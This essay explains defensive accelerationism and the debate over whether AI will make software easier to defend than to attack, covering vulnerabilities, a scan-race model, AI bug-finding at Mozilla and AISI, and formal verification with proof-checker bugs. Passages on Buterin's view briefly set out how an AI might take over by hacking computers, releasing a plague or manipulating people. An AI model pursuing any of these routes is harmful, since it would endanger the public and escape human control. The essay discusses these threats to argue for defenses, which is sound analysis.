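# Defensive accelerationism and the claim that AI can make software secure

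## What defensive accelerationism is and what secure software means

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is the view that people should develop defensive, decentralized and democratic technologies ahead of offensive ones. Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the Ethereum blockchain, set out the position in *My techno-optimism* (2023). D/acc covers vaccines, air filters, supply chains and public debate as well as computers. Buterin has come to believe that AI can make software easier to defend than to attack. Many people expect the reverse, because an AI that is good at finding flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

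### From bug to patch

Suppose a small company sells a booking program to 2,000 dental clinics. Patients open a web page, type a name and pick a time. The programmer who wrote the form reserved memory for a name of 64 characters but forgot the line of code that rejects longer names. Immediately after the name in memory, the program stores a single character that marks the visitor as a patient or a staff member.

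One day a patient with a very long name makes an appointment. The extra letters run past the end of the space and overwrite the mark. The program can't interpret the result, so it stops, and the receptionist restarts it. The program has a bug, a mistake that makes it behave in a way its makers did not intend. Large programs contain many bugs, and most cause no more harm than this one has so far.

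Then a stranger who has noticed the crash works out its cause. If the 65th character is an S, the program treats the visitor as staff and opens every patient's records. The missing line is therefore a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner forbids. The vulnerability has existed since the company shipped the program, but the stranger is the first to see it. If the programmer had stored the page's background color right after the name instead, the same mistake would have been an ordinary bug.

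To use the vulnerability, the stranger needs an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Here it can be a short script, written in an afternoon, that fills the form with 64 letters and an S and then copies out the records. For a modern phone or web browser, skilled people can take months to turn a flaw into an exploit, and they often have to combine several vulnerabilities, one to get in and another to get further.

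The patch, or repair, is the forgotten line of code. Writing it takes minutes, but somebody has to know that it is missing. Until the software's makers find out, no patch exists, and the flaw is called a zero-day, named for the zero days they have had to work on it. Attackers prize zero-days because even a clinic that installs every update within the hour has no patch to install against them.

Publishing the patch is also dangerous, because anybody can now compare the old version with the new one, spot the added line and learn where the hole was. The time between a repair becoming visible and users installing it is what security people call the patch gap. During that time a clinic runs software with a publicly known weakness. If the company's own tester had typed in a long name before the release, the company could have avoided all this by fixing the hole before the stranger could find it.

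### The balance between offense and defense

The offense-defense balance compares the money, skilled labor, computing and time that attackers and defenders need. A domain is defense-dominant when protecting something in it takes fewer resources than successfully attacking it, and offense-dominant when a successful attack takes fewer.

Suppose the booking company spends $5,000, or $2.50 per clinic, on testing and better programming tools, and this removes every flaw of the long-name kind. An attacker who wants the records must now find a subtler flaw, which would take $200,000 of specialists' time. On these invented figures, booking software is strongly defense-dominant.

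Break-ins would still happen. If 300 of the clinics never install the new version, the attacker can rerun the old script for almost nothing, and 300 sets of records will leak even though defense is cheap. A clinic that did everything right may also be breached if one of its patients is a head of government and a foreign intelligence service is willing to spend $200,000 on the attack. The balance measures what protection costs. Whether and how soon people buy it depends, among other things, on whether the party that would have to pay for the repair is the one harmed by the break-in.

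Attacks can also be rare where offense has the advantage. A brick costs less than a window, so windows are offense-dominant, yet most windows are intact because few people want to break them and those who do may be punished. The number of break-ins alone therefore doesn't show which side has the advantage.

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, expect something like the story of the 300 clinics to happen on a large scale. They think AI will probably favor defense in the end, above all in systems that are easy to patch and verify, such as phones, web browsers and major internet services. But cars, electrical transformers and fridges are now connected to the internet too, and banks and airlines run old systems on their networks. Owners will not patch all of these fast enough, so the two foresee "a few years of constant hacks" first. Both know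 the field, but they could be wrong about the years of hacks or about the eventual advantage for defense. Still, it is consistent to expect both.

### Where d/acc came from

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for using markets to build it. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, had already been gaining followers for some months. Its adherents think technological progress has enormous benefits and want to bring them about sooner.

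Buterin's essay of 27 November 2023 answered both sympathetically. He wrote that delaying technology by even a decade does great harm, pointed to the rise in life expectancy over the past century, and thought American drug regulators were far too cautious. But he disagreed with the accelerationists about the direction technology should take. He argued that some technologies make the world better much more reliably than others, and that the profit motive alone will not lead people to choose them. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He also thought AI was a special case, a new type of mind that might overtake the human one, and took seriously the possibility that it could kill everyone.

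Buterin was just as uneasy about the remedies. Too many plans to save the world, he wrote, give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope it will use that power wisely. OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on grounds it would not explain, and had then faced a staff revolt. Buterin had also run nine polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see advanced AI in the hands of a single body with a ten-year lead or delayed by ten years for everybody. A majority chose delay in all nine. The samples were small and limited to people who happened to see his posts, so the results reflect his own circles more than the public.

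Vitalik Buterin wanted a way of dealing with dangerous technology that did not need a trustworthy guardian. He wrote that the "d" in d/acc can stand for many things, particularly defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. He linked the first three with an argument about geography. Switzerland can leave much of its government to cantons and referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade, while the open Eurasian steppe produced nothing similar. Where defense is easy, people can do without a strong protector who may turn on them. By this reasoning, secure computers have political value in addition to preventing theft, because a safer internet gives governments less need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers.

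"Differential" refers to the order in which technologies arrive, and the idea is older than d/acc. Buterin credits it to the literature of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, where it is called differential technology development. According to the online essay *Beyond Defensive Technology*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea, and Anders Sandberg, Allan Dafoe and others developed it in a later paper that recommends delaying technologies that raise risks and advancing those that lower them. Buterin differs mostly in insisting that the defenses should not depend on a central authority.

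Buterin sorted defense into four kinds, two physical and two concerned with information. Large-scale physical defense includes missile shields and resilient infrastructure, which he thought was the most underrated part because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. Biological defense includes air filtering, early detection of epidemics, and vaccines that local facilities can make. The two kinds of information defense differ in whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers attacks where they can agree, such as someone breaking into your computer and emptying your wallet. Info defense covers cases where they often can't, such as someone spreading a disputed story. Buterin's favorite example of info defense was Community Notes on Twitter, which are corrections that appear when users of differing politics approve them.

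Buterin begins his passage on cyber defense by conceding that security professionals generally regard the current state of computer security as "pretty terrible". He then offers cryptocurrency as a counterexample. Anyone who could break into the owners' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of the money has stayed where it was for over a decade. The example carries some weight because so much money gives attackers a strong reason to try, but it is weaker as evidence about the balance between offense and defense. Buterin gives no figure for what owners spend on protection, he admits that more is lost than he would like, and people guarding a fortune in digital money probably take more care than a small business such as a dental clinic.

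He also admitted that technologies don't divide perfectly into offensive and defensive. Nuclear weapons favor offense, while nuclear power favors neither side and is good for human flourishing. An AI that finds bugs is at least as hard to classify, because the booking company's tester can use it to defend the software and the stranger can use the same program to attack it.

### From four defenses to three technologies

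In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) restated the idea and argued that each part needs the others. If people accelerate in a decentralized way but neglect defense, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or someone poses as their protector and stays in power permanently. If they build defenses but entrust them to a central power, that power may become the source of danger. Holding technology back altogether also fails, in his view, because whoever cheats most gets ahead.

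Buterin found the objection from people who work on AI safety the most compelling. They argued that defensive technologies are fine if we have fifty years, but that AI as capable as people may be three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin accepted much of this. He proposed legal liability for the harm AI does and, if that turned out to be too little, a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. He regarded both as stopgaps, because he thought that whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. The delay is useful only if people spend it building something that lasts.

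That brought him back to defense, and he asked more specifically how an AI might take over the world. It might hack our computers, release a plague, or persuade us to trust it or to distrust one another. He proposed cyber, biological and info defense against these threats. Computer security had been one item in a broad program in 2023, and it was now one of three barriers against an AI takeover. He also suggested making owners liable for the damage when an AI hijacks their equipment, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

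His reasons for optimism included three technologies that have improved enough to make "much better cybersecurity possible". The dental clinics can serve as an example of what each would do.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. A computer checks the proof. The company might specify that no visitor without a staff password ever sees another patient's records. A tester tries only some names, but a proof has to hold for every name anyone could type, so an attempted proof would have failed at the 65th character and led the programmer to the missing line.

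Sandboxing limits what a program can reach if it misbehaves or an attacker takes it over. If the company runs the public booking form in a sandbox that has no access to the records, the stranger's S still makes the form misbehave but doesn't expose the records. Web browsers already sandbox the pages people visit in roughly this way.

Secure hardware modules are separate chips that protect a few secrets even when an intruder controls the rest of the machine. The clinic could encrypt its records and keep the key on such a chip, which would unlock them only for someone with a staff card. Many phones contain one of these chips, and the 2023 essay compared it to a much smaller high-security operating system inside the phone.

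Buterin mentioned the three in a single sentence and gave no measurements of their progress. He included AI in formal verification in an imagined scene set in 2042, where personal AI assistants check the proofs that the cryptography protecting people's shared air-quality data works.

### The claim

In his writing of 2025 and 2026, Buterin argued more clearly that AI can make software easier to defend than to attack by proving programs correct, finding bugs before release and rewriting unsafe code. In a post of 18 May 2026, which appears in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he wrote that many people have claimed that bug-finding with AI will make secure code impossible. He called his own view "much more optimistic", largely because AI can also help to write proofs.

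This claim is weaker than saying that software will have no bugs. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to a scenario in which a superhuman AI defeats humanity, expects bugs to survive even when every developer has a highly intelligent bug finder. One reason is that people's intentions are complicated. For example, clinics must decide whether a parent may see a seventeen-year-old's appointments before anyone can prove that their program handles this correctly, and if they choose a bad rule, the program will enforce it even with a flawless proof. The other reason is that makers of unimportant software will use cheaper programming to add features and will tolerate the bugs. He limits the claim to cases such as whether an attacker can gain "root access to the thing keeping us alive", where root access means complete control of a machine.

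The claim about software also does not extend to every domain. If defense won everywhere, d/acc would have no purpose, because nobody would need to advance defense ahead of offense. The 2023 essay describes biology as a field in which attack was getting easier, because a person could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory for synthesis and receive the result within five days. Someone can accept this and still believe that AI can make software secure. Secure software would not show that we are safe from an engineered plague.

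The claim also has no date. Buterin describes an "endgame", and Schneier and Raghavan say "eventually", so a bad year for break-ins wouldn't refute either position. This makes both hard to test. The evidence that can count for or against them is the two costs in the definition. The first is what it takes to find flaws in software, prove it correct or repair it with the help of AI, and the second is what it then takes to break in.

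## Why AI might favor those who defend software

Buterin (2026) makes the fullest case for expecting these two costs to move in the defenders' favor, in *A shallow dive into formal verification*. He expects increasingly strong AI models to find bugs automatically, and he expects AI to produce so much hasty code that the number of bugs will rise. But he regards these problems as temporary and expects defenders to end up better off than they were before AI.

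He doesn't number his premises, and he takes one of them from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Put in order, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A given program contains a finite number of bugs.
2. Its developers can search the code before anyone else sees it.
3. A bug that they repair stays repaired.
4. AI makes it much cheaper to search code and to prove it correct.
5. A dangerous transition therefore ends in a state that favors defenders more than the past did.

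The idea that bugs are finite comes from Mozilla's April 2026 post *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla's engineers had just used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave only to selected organizations, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which they fixed in Firefox 150. They wrote that until then nobody could search a browser thoroughly, while an attacker needed only one vulnerability. Automated tools missed many bugs that a skilled person could find by reading the code, so an attacker could spend months of expensive labor finding one and be fairly sure that the defenders didn't know about it. If a machine can cheaply find everything a skilled person can, that work gives the attacker much less of an advantage.

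Mozilla reported that the model missed no category of bug that people can find, and that it found none that an elite researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla attributes this to Firefox's modular design, which lets people reason about one part at a time. Mozilla's report is good evidence from people who know their own program well, but it covers only the bugs that were found, and any bug too subtle for both the researchers and the model would still be in the browser.

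Buterin points out that Mozilla reached its hopeful conclusion without mentioning formal verification. He sees AI-assisted proof as speeding up a long improvement in software security that already had at least six other causes: type systems (which reject code that, say, adds a name to a number), memory-safe languages, better software architecture, better testing, accumulated knowledge of which coding patterns are dangerous, and a growing stock of audited libraries that programmers can reuse.

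### A race between two searchers

A simple mathematical model shows how much each premise contributes. Suppose the dental booking program has N vulnerabilities. The developers scan it k times. Each scan finds each remaining vulnerability with probability p, and the developers fix the ones it finds before scanning again. An attacker then scans the program once and finds each vulnerability that is left with probability q.

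A given vulnerability survives the developers' scans with probability (1 − p)^k, so the attacker finds it with probability q(1 − p)^k. The chance that the attacker finds at least one of the N is therefore

1 − (1 − q(1 − p)^k)^N.

With 100 vulnerabilities and equally good tools on both sides (p = q = 0.3), the formula gives these results:

| Scans by the developers | Vulnerabilities left, on average | Chance that one scan by the attacker finds any | Chance that any are left at all |
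|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 17 | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 57% | 94% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 13% | 38% |
| 20 | 0.08 | 2.4% | 7.7% |

After ten scans, the developers have removed 97 of the 100 vulnerabilities, but the attacker still gets in more often than not. After ten more scans, the attacker almost never gets in. The developers win with tools no better than the attacker's because they scan first and their repairs accumulate. They would lose if they could not scan first or if repaired bugs came back.

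The model also gives a reason to expect the transition to be dangerous. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, the security researcher Chauvin calls the old situation "sparse sampling". Attackers and defenders each examined a small part of a huge amount of code, so they rarely found the same bugs, and the bugs attackers found usually stayed usable. He thinks AI is moving both sides toward dense sampling, where defenders find nearly every bug and attackers are left with none that only they know about.

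Suppose each side scans the program once, with the same probability x of finding each of its 100 bugs. On average, the attacker then finds 100 × x(1 − x) bugs that the defenders missed. If AI raises both sides' abilities together from x = 0.02, that number climbs from about two to 25 at x = 0.5, then falls back to about two at x = 0.98. The defenders are better off than they were at the start only if x rises above 0.98.

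Chauvin guesses that Mythos and earlier methods together found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code people examined with them. But if 20 severe vulnerabilities remain, an attacker's scan with only a 5 percent chance of finding each one would still find at least one 64 percent of the time.

### Hard bugs, later models and new releases

The example so far assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. Suppose the software also has five hard bugs, each of which a scan by the developers finds with probability 0.02, and the attacker has a later model that finds each bug with probability 0.5. After the developers have run 20 scans, the attacker has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one bug, and nearly all of that chance comes from the five hard ones.

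If the developers get the later model first and scan five more times with it, the attacker's chance drops to about 5 percent. This is the argument for giving makers of critical software early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But the head start may be short. Bruce Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), notes that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable in capability to Mythos. The company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models.

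The answer depends largely on how many hard-to-find bugs real programs contain. Chauvin thinks there are few, because severe vulnerabilities tend to be easy to spot for anyone reading the right lines and looking for them. He makes exceptions for bugs where a program uses memory it has already released, race conditions (which appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order) and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. He is least sure about the cryptographic weaknesses, which is awkward for Buterin because cryptography protects the money on Ethereum.

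Buterin puts so much weight on proof partly because it can protect against attackers with better models. A better model may find bugs that every earlier scan missed, but it doesn't help an attacker with a class of bugs that a proof has ruled out, as long as the proof establishes the right property and covers the right part of the system.

Software also keeps changing. Suppose each release of the booking program adds ten easy vulnerabilities and the developers scan 15 times before shipping it. With q = 0.3, an attacker who scans each release once has a 1.4 percent chance of finding a vulnerability the developers missed in any one release, but about a 51 percent chance over 50 releases. If the developers scanned each release 25 times, the chance over 50 releases would be 2 percent. If AI wrote ten times as much code with ten times as many bugs, seven more scans per release would more than offset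 the extra bugs, though each scan would cover ten times as much code.

Hard bugs accumulate. If each release adds just one and the developers scan 25 times, every version they ship will contain about 1.5 of them on average. Mozilla says in a footnote that if AI writes code people can no longer understand, bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. The company therefore wants to keep critical software simple enough for people to follow. Its optimism depends on this condition, which readers of the headline could easily miss.

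The model also favors defenders by assuming that scans are independent. In practice, an AI tool that has missed a bug five times will probably miss it a sixth time, so 20 scans with one tool may be equivalent to far fewer than 20 independent scans. But an attacker who uses the same tool will tend to miss the same bugs, which Chauvin counts as an advantage for defenders.

### "You win by paying more"

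Buterin quotes several people who draw the opposite conclusion from the same progress in AI. One argument comes from Drew Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), which uses AISI's test of Mythos to argue that defenders must spend more tokens securing a system than attackers spend breaking it. Tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for.

AISI had several models attack a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, which cost $12,500 for Mythos. Mythos completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, and no other model completed it. Breunig found it most striking that none of the models given this budget showed signs of diminishing returns.

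He reasoned that if spending more always uncovers more holes, a defender must spend more on finding them than attackers will. "You don't get points for being clever. You win by paying more." He compared this to proof of work, in which participants in cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin compete by using computing power. Cheaper tokens wouldn't help, because attackers would get them too, and how much an attacker will pay depends on what the exploit is worth.

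Breunig expects programmers to add a hardening phase after development and review, in which AI hunts for exploits until the budget runs out. He also thinks shared open-source code will matter more, since the companies that rely on a library can together spend more on securing it than any one of them could spend on securing its own replacement. But he admits that attackers will also spend more on a popular library because it is a more valuable target.

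Buterin has a political reason to resist this, because d/acc is meant to let people do without a strong protector. He fears an internet where safety comes only from huge organizations that hunt down potential attackers around the world. Others had already concluded that developers should stop publishing their source code. That might not help for long, because Schneier expects AI to become good enough to find vulnerabilities in a copy of the finished product without the source.

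The last column of the table counters Breunig's argument. After 20 scans there is a 7.7 percent chance that any vulnerability is left, so even an attacker with an unlimited budget has at most a 7.7 percent chance of finding one. AISI's experiment doesn't test this, because it measured how far a model could get through a fixed network, while Breunig's argument is about what happens when someone keeps fixing the vulnerabilities.

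Breunig's argument is stronger when bugs are hard to find. Suppose that both sides find each of five hard bugs with probability 0.02 per scan. After the developers scan 20 times, an attacker who also scans 20 times has a 71 percent chance of finding a bug they missed, and one who scans 200 times almost always finds one. To hold an attacker with unlimited scans to about an 8 percent chance, the developers would need 200 scans, which would cost $2.5 million at AISI's price per attempt. A browser maker might be able to afford that, but a company that sells software to dental clinics would not. Even here, the developers' cost depends on how hard the bugs are to find, not on the attacker's budget. Breunig would be right about any defender who can't afford enough scans to find all the bugs, or if the supply of bugs were endless.

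Readers of the forum Hacker News also objected that the costs aren't symmetrical. Each attacker has to run a separate scan, while the developer's one scan can find what all of them would have found. One of these readers and PentesterLab (2026), a site that teaches security testing, also point out that when an attacker has to combine several exploits, defenders need to break only one link in the chain. If an attacker has a 57 percent chance of getting through each of three independent layers, as with the booking program after ten scans, the chance of getting through all three is about 19 percent.

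But attackers have more than one way into a large organization. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published an opposing model a month after Buterin's essay. Its paper *Core Collapse* (2026) gives the probability of a breach an "OR-of-ANDs" structure, in which an attacker must complete every step along a path but needs only one path to work. If a network had ten independent paths, each with that 19 percent chance, an attacker would get in about 88 percent of the time. Adding layers to each path and closing paths both help, but the Alliance worries that the number of combinations a defender must consider grows much faster than the number of parts.

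### Schneier's condition

Schneier's view changed during the months when these models appeared. In October 2025 he, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron published *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* on his blog, Schneier on Security. They wrote that the balance had long favored attackers and that AI threatened "to tip the scales completely". They speculated that AI might help defenders too.

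By April 2026 Schneier was more hopeful. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* contains the idea behind Buterin's third premise, that a defender who patches a vulnerability can "deny it to attackers forever". An attacker who finds one has no such lasting advantage, because it may later be patched. But Schneier left open how much better AI would get at writing secure code, how common subtle vulnerabilities were, and whether attackers could corrupt the defenders' own AI systems. He was less confident that AI could patch vulnerabilities than that it could find them, because patching requires a broader understanding of the program and more testing.

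When Mozilla announced its results, Schneier agreed with it in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favors defenders, "assuming the defenders can patch, and push those patches out to users quickly".

The race model leaves out that condition, so in it a repair protects everyone as soon as the developers make it. In practice, every old bug that AI finds in software already on people's machines opens a new patch gap, while a bug that developers find before release opens none because no one has a copy that needs updating. Chauvin therefore expects a rough 2026 and 2027, while AI works through decades of existing code, and an easier time once developers scan everything before shipping it. Schneier also expects the worst to come first, and adds in an essay of 14 May that finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it.

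There are already some signs of the bad middle part of the race, when attackers and defenders have both become good at finding bugs but neither finds nearly all of them. zkSecurity, a firm that works on the security of cryptographic software, wrote in 2026 that total losses had not fallen, that attacks on smaller projects were rising steeply and that most attackers were adapting faster than most defenders. This is one firm's impression of a field where thieves can easily make money, so it may not apply to browsers or clinics.

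Anthropic has also forecast a difficult period for defenders before software security improves. It compared AI to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers helped attackers at first and are now a standard part of defense. Anthropic sells AI models, so its optimism deserves some skepticism. Fuzzers are also an imperfect precedent because, as Chauvin points out, they take so much labor to set up that they leave a lot of critical code unexamined.

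Even if software had no bugs left to exploit, attackers would have other options. Schneier expects them to turn to people, for example by tricking a receptionist into giving away a password, and AI-generated voices and faces make that easier. Chauvin thinks that breaking into live networks, as opposed to finding flaws in code, strongly favors offense and may continue to for a long time. Many small organizations have been safe mainly because robbing them wasn't worth a skilled criminal's time, and an AI that does the work cheaply removes that protection.

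## How a program is proved correct

Hard-to-find bugs are a problem for defenders, because a developer who has scanned a program 25 times still doesn't know whether one is left. A proof can rule such bugs out. People write the program and a specification of what it should do, then build a proof that the program meets the specification. They give the proof to a checker, a small program that accepts or rejects it.

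### A transfer from start to finish

Suppose a program keeps everyone's money in a list b, where b[Ann] is Ann's balance. This function moves an amount v from one account to another (":=" means "becomes"):

```
transfer(from, to, v):
    x := b[from]
    y := b[to]
    b[from] := x − v
    b[to]   := y + v
```

A transfer should neither create nor destroy money, so the specification is that the sum of all balances never changes. It has two halves. The precondition is what must be true before the function runs, and the postcondition is what must be true when it has finished. Programmers often write them in curly brackets on either side of the code, a notation they call a Hoare triple after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

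{ 0 ≤ v ≤ b[from] }  transfer(from, to, v)  { Σb′ = Σb }

Σb is the sum of the balances before the transfer, and Σb′ is the sum afterwards. In words, if the sender has at least v, the transfer does not change the total.

The proof seems to take one line. The sender's balance falls by v, the recipient's rises by v and nothing else changes, so Σb′ = Σb − v + v = Σb. If Ann has 100, Ben has 50 and she sends him 30, they end up with 70 and 80, which still total 150.

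A checker rejects this argument. Under its rules, writing to b[to] is known to leave b[from] unchanged only if the two accounts are different, and the precondition doesn't guarantee that. So the proof needs a second case, in which Ann sends 30 to herself. The function reads her balance twice and gets 100 both times. It writes 70, then overwrites it with 100 + 30 = 130. Finishing the proof would require showing that Σb + 30 = Σb, which is impossible because the program doesn't meet its specification.

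CodeHawks' *Self-Transfer in `_transfer` Creates Tokens Out of Thin Air* (2025), an entry from a beginners' auditing contest, describes the same bug. Anyone can trigger it as often as they like. Each time someone transfers their whole balance to themselves, it doubles, so ten transfers turn 100 tokens into 102,400.

In September 2020 an attacker used a bug of this kind to get control of $8 million on bZx, a lending platform that runs on smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain that hold and move money). *DeFi 项目 bZx-iToken 盗币事件分析* (昏鸦, 2020), an analysis from the Chinese security firm Knownsec, traced the theft to a function that computed both new balances from the old ones without checking that the sender and receiver were different accounts. Two security companies had spent 19 person-weeks auditing the code and missed the bug, according to *Preventing an $8M attack on Ethereum's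 bZx deFI platform with property-based testing* (Milo, 2020). The attacker returned the money after getting caught, as The Block's *DeFi protocol bZx attacked once again, lost $8 million* reported. An attempt to prove the code correct would have exposed the self-transfer problem even if no one suspected it, provided that bZx had thought to require that transfers keep the sum of the balances constant.

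The repair is to read the recipient's balance only after changing the sender's. With S standing for the sum at the start, the proof can then follow the code line by line:

```
{ 0 ≤ v ≤ b[from]  and  Σb = S }
    b[from] := b[from] − v
{ Σb = S − v }
    b[to] := b[to] + v
{ Σb = S }
```

The first line lowers the sum by v and the second raises it by v, whichever accounts they change, so the proof no longer needs two cases. Ann's balance goes from 100 to 70 and back to 100.

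Another gap is that Ethereum tokens usually store a balance as a whole number of at most 2²⁵⁶ − 1, and a sum over that limit can wrap around to a small number. RareSkills, a site that teaches blockchain programming, first assumes in a tutorial that the sender's and receiver's balances together stay under the limit. It then plans to replace the assumption with an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every function preserves. The invariant can be that the sum of all balances equals the total supply of tokens, which stays under the limit. The functions that create and destroy tokens change the supply, so each needs its own proof.

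### What the specification leaves out

The repaired function meets its specification, but a stranger can still use it to rob Ann because the specification doesn't restrict who may order a transfer. If the stranger calls transfer(Ann, stranger, 100), the sum stays the same and Ann has nothing.

A function that does nothing at all would also meet this specification, and so would one that always paid the wrong person. To close these gaps we have to add the caller to the specification:

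- If the caller is neither the owner of the "from" account nor someone the owner has authorized, then b′ = b.
- If the caller may order the transfer and the accounts differ, then b′[from] = b[from] − v, b′[to] = b[to] + v, and every other balance is unchanged.
- If the two accounts are the same, then b′ = b.

The function as written fails the first condition, and a programmer trying to prove that condition would discover that a check on the caller is missing. But this works only if somebody thought to write a condition about strangers. Buterin attributes failures of verified software mainly to two causes, forgetting to specify a property and proving only part of a system correct.

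Preconditions need the same care. The proof above does not apply if another part of the program requests a transfer of more money than the sender has. A careless author can even write a precondition that no value satisfies, such as v < 0 together with v > 5. Any postcondition can then be proved, because no value that meets the precondition could violate it.

More serious specifications have limits too. Buterin gives the example of a theorem about how the messaging app Signal sets up encryption keys. It shows that an eavesdropper who could tell such a key from a random one could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. That is a strong result, but it covers only attackers who listen without interfering, and it depends on the problem being hard.

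Proof is most useful when the goal is much simpler than the program. Buterin's example is the STARK, a method that lets a computer confirm the result of a long calculation without repeating it. The software is very complicated, but its main security property fits in one sentence: if the software accepts the claim that program P turns input x into output y, then either somebody has broken the underlying cryptography or P(x) = y. For the dental clinics' rules about parents and teenagers, the specification might be as long as the code and just as easy to get wrong. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) expects that as AI takes over the proving, the hard part will become writing the specification. He still counts this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

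### Why nobody has to read the proof

It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication, no matter how the answer was found. Proofs written for a computer have the same property because each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the checker only has to know the rules. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare such a proof to a certificate in cryptography, where a small trusted checker checks the result of a search that may be untrustworthy.

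Because a program checks the proof, its length doesn't matter. In 2026 Anthropic announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which people also write proofs. The theorem itself takes one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A reader who understands that line and the definitions behind it, and who trusts the checker, can skip the rest. Kleppmann thinks it does little harm if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, since the checker will reject it and the AI can try again.

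The checker is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, a paper about proofs sent by untrusted parties, therefore requires the checker to be small, simple and readable. The programs that search for proofs can be "large and ugly", because a mistake in them only produces a proof that fails the check.

Even small checkers have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar used AI to help produce an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he published. The conjecture, still unsolved, is that you always reach 1 if you keep halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. According to a Lean developer's account, quoted by forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's kernel, its built-in checker, had skipped one check. The proof also passed a week-old version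 of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, because nanoda had an unrelated bug. The developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving a minimal example. They also fixed several other bugs that could make it accept invalid proofs. The Lean Language Reference lists these in *Lean 4.33.0* (2026).

An ordinary mistake in a proof would not trigger the bug, because it was reachable only by code that bypassed Lean's normal input and sent unusual definitions straight to the kernel. But Buterin wants proofs to hold up against powerful AI adversaries, which might look for this kind of bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped find another of the kernel bugs in July, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

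Using several checkers helps if different people wrote them independently. *Lean4Lean*, a checker for Lean written in Lean, had led its makers to an earlier bug, but it did not help with the Collatz bug, since they had copied that part of the design from the official kernel.

The manual's guide, *Validating a Lean Proof*, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem's statement in a separate trusted file. A tool then builds the proof inside a sandbox, runs it through more than one checker and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The person must still trust the logic, the tool, the sandbox and their own reading of the statement, and assume that the checkers do not all share a bug.

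Lean can settle a calculation by running compiled code, which is faster but adds the compiler to the list of things that must be trusted. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reported an operation for cutting a piece out of a text where Lean's logical definition gave an empty result and the compiled version gave the entire text. Combining the two answers yields a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and for this one they included the compiler shortcut.

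Another weak point of proofs about software is that they rely on a mathematical description of the programming language, which has to match what the machine does. Yoichi Hirai, who works on verification for Ethereum, suggests using languages that can be described in a few pages instead of tens of thousands, so that anyone interested can check that the description matches (Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*).

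### Solvers and proof assistants

People who want to prove something about a program mostly choose between two kinds of tool. The first kind relies on automatic solvers, and includes Dafny, a language with built-in verification, and Verus, which checks Rust programs. The programmer writes preconditions and postconditions next to the code, and the tool turns them into a logical formula. A solver then searches for a counterexample, a set of values that satisfies the precondition but breaks the postcondition. For the first version of the transfer, one counterexample is "from and to are both Ann, and v is 1". If the solver proves that none exists, the program passes.

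The programmer may still have to give the solver facts, such as that raising one entry of a list by 30 raises the sum by 30. A loop usually needs an invariant, a condition that holds on every pass. The token contract in the RareSkills tutorial stores the total supply but not the sum of the balances, so the tutorial adds a variable, used only in the proof, that tracks the sum as balances change.

When a solver runs out of time, the programmer doesn't know whether the program is wrong or the question was too hard. A small edit elsewhere in the program can also turn a success into a timeout. The solver and the code that translates the program into formulas are usually part of the trusted computing base, and both are much larger than a proof assistant's kernel.

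In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an AI directs the argument. The proof assistant shows what remains to be proved, and each command simplifies it, splits it into cases or finishes it. The kernel checks the finished proof. For the first transfer function, the user would be left to prove b[Ann] + v = b[Ann], which points to the bug.

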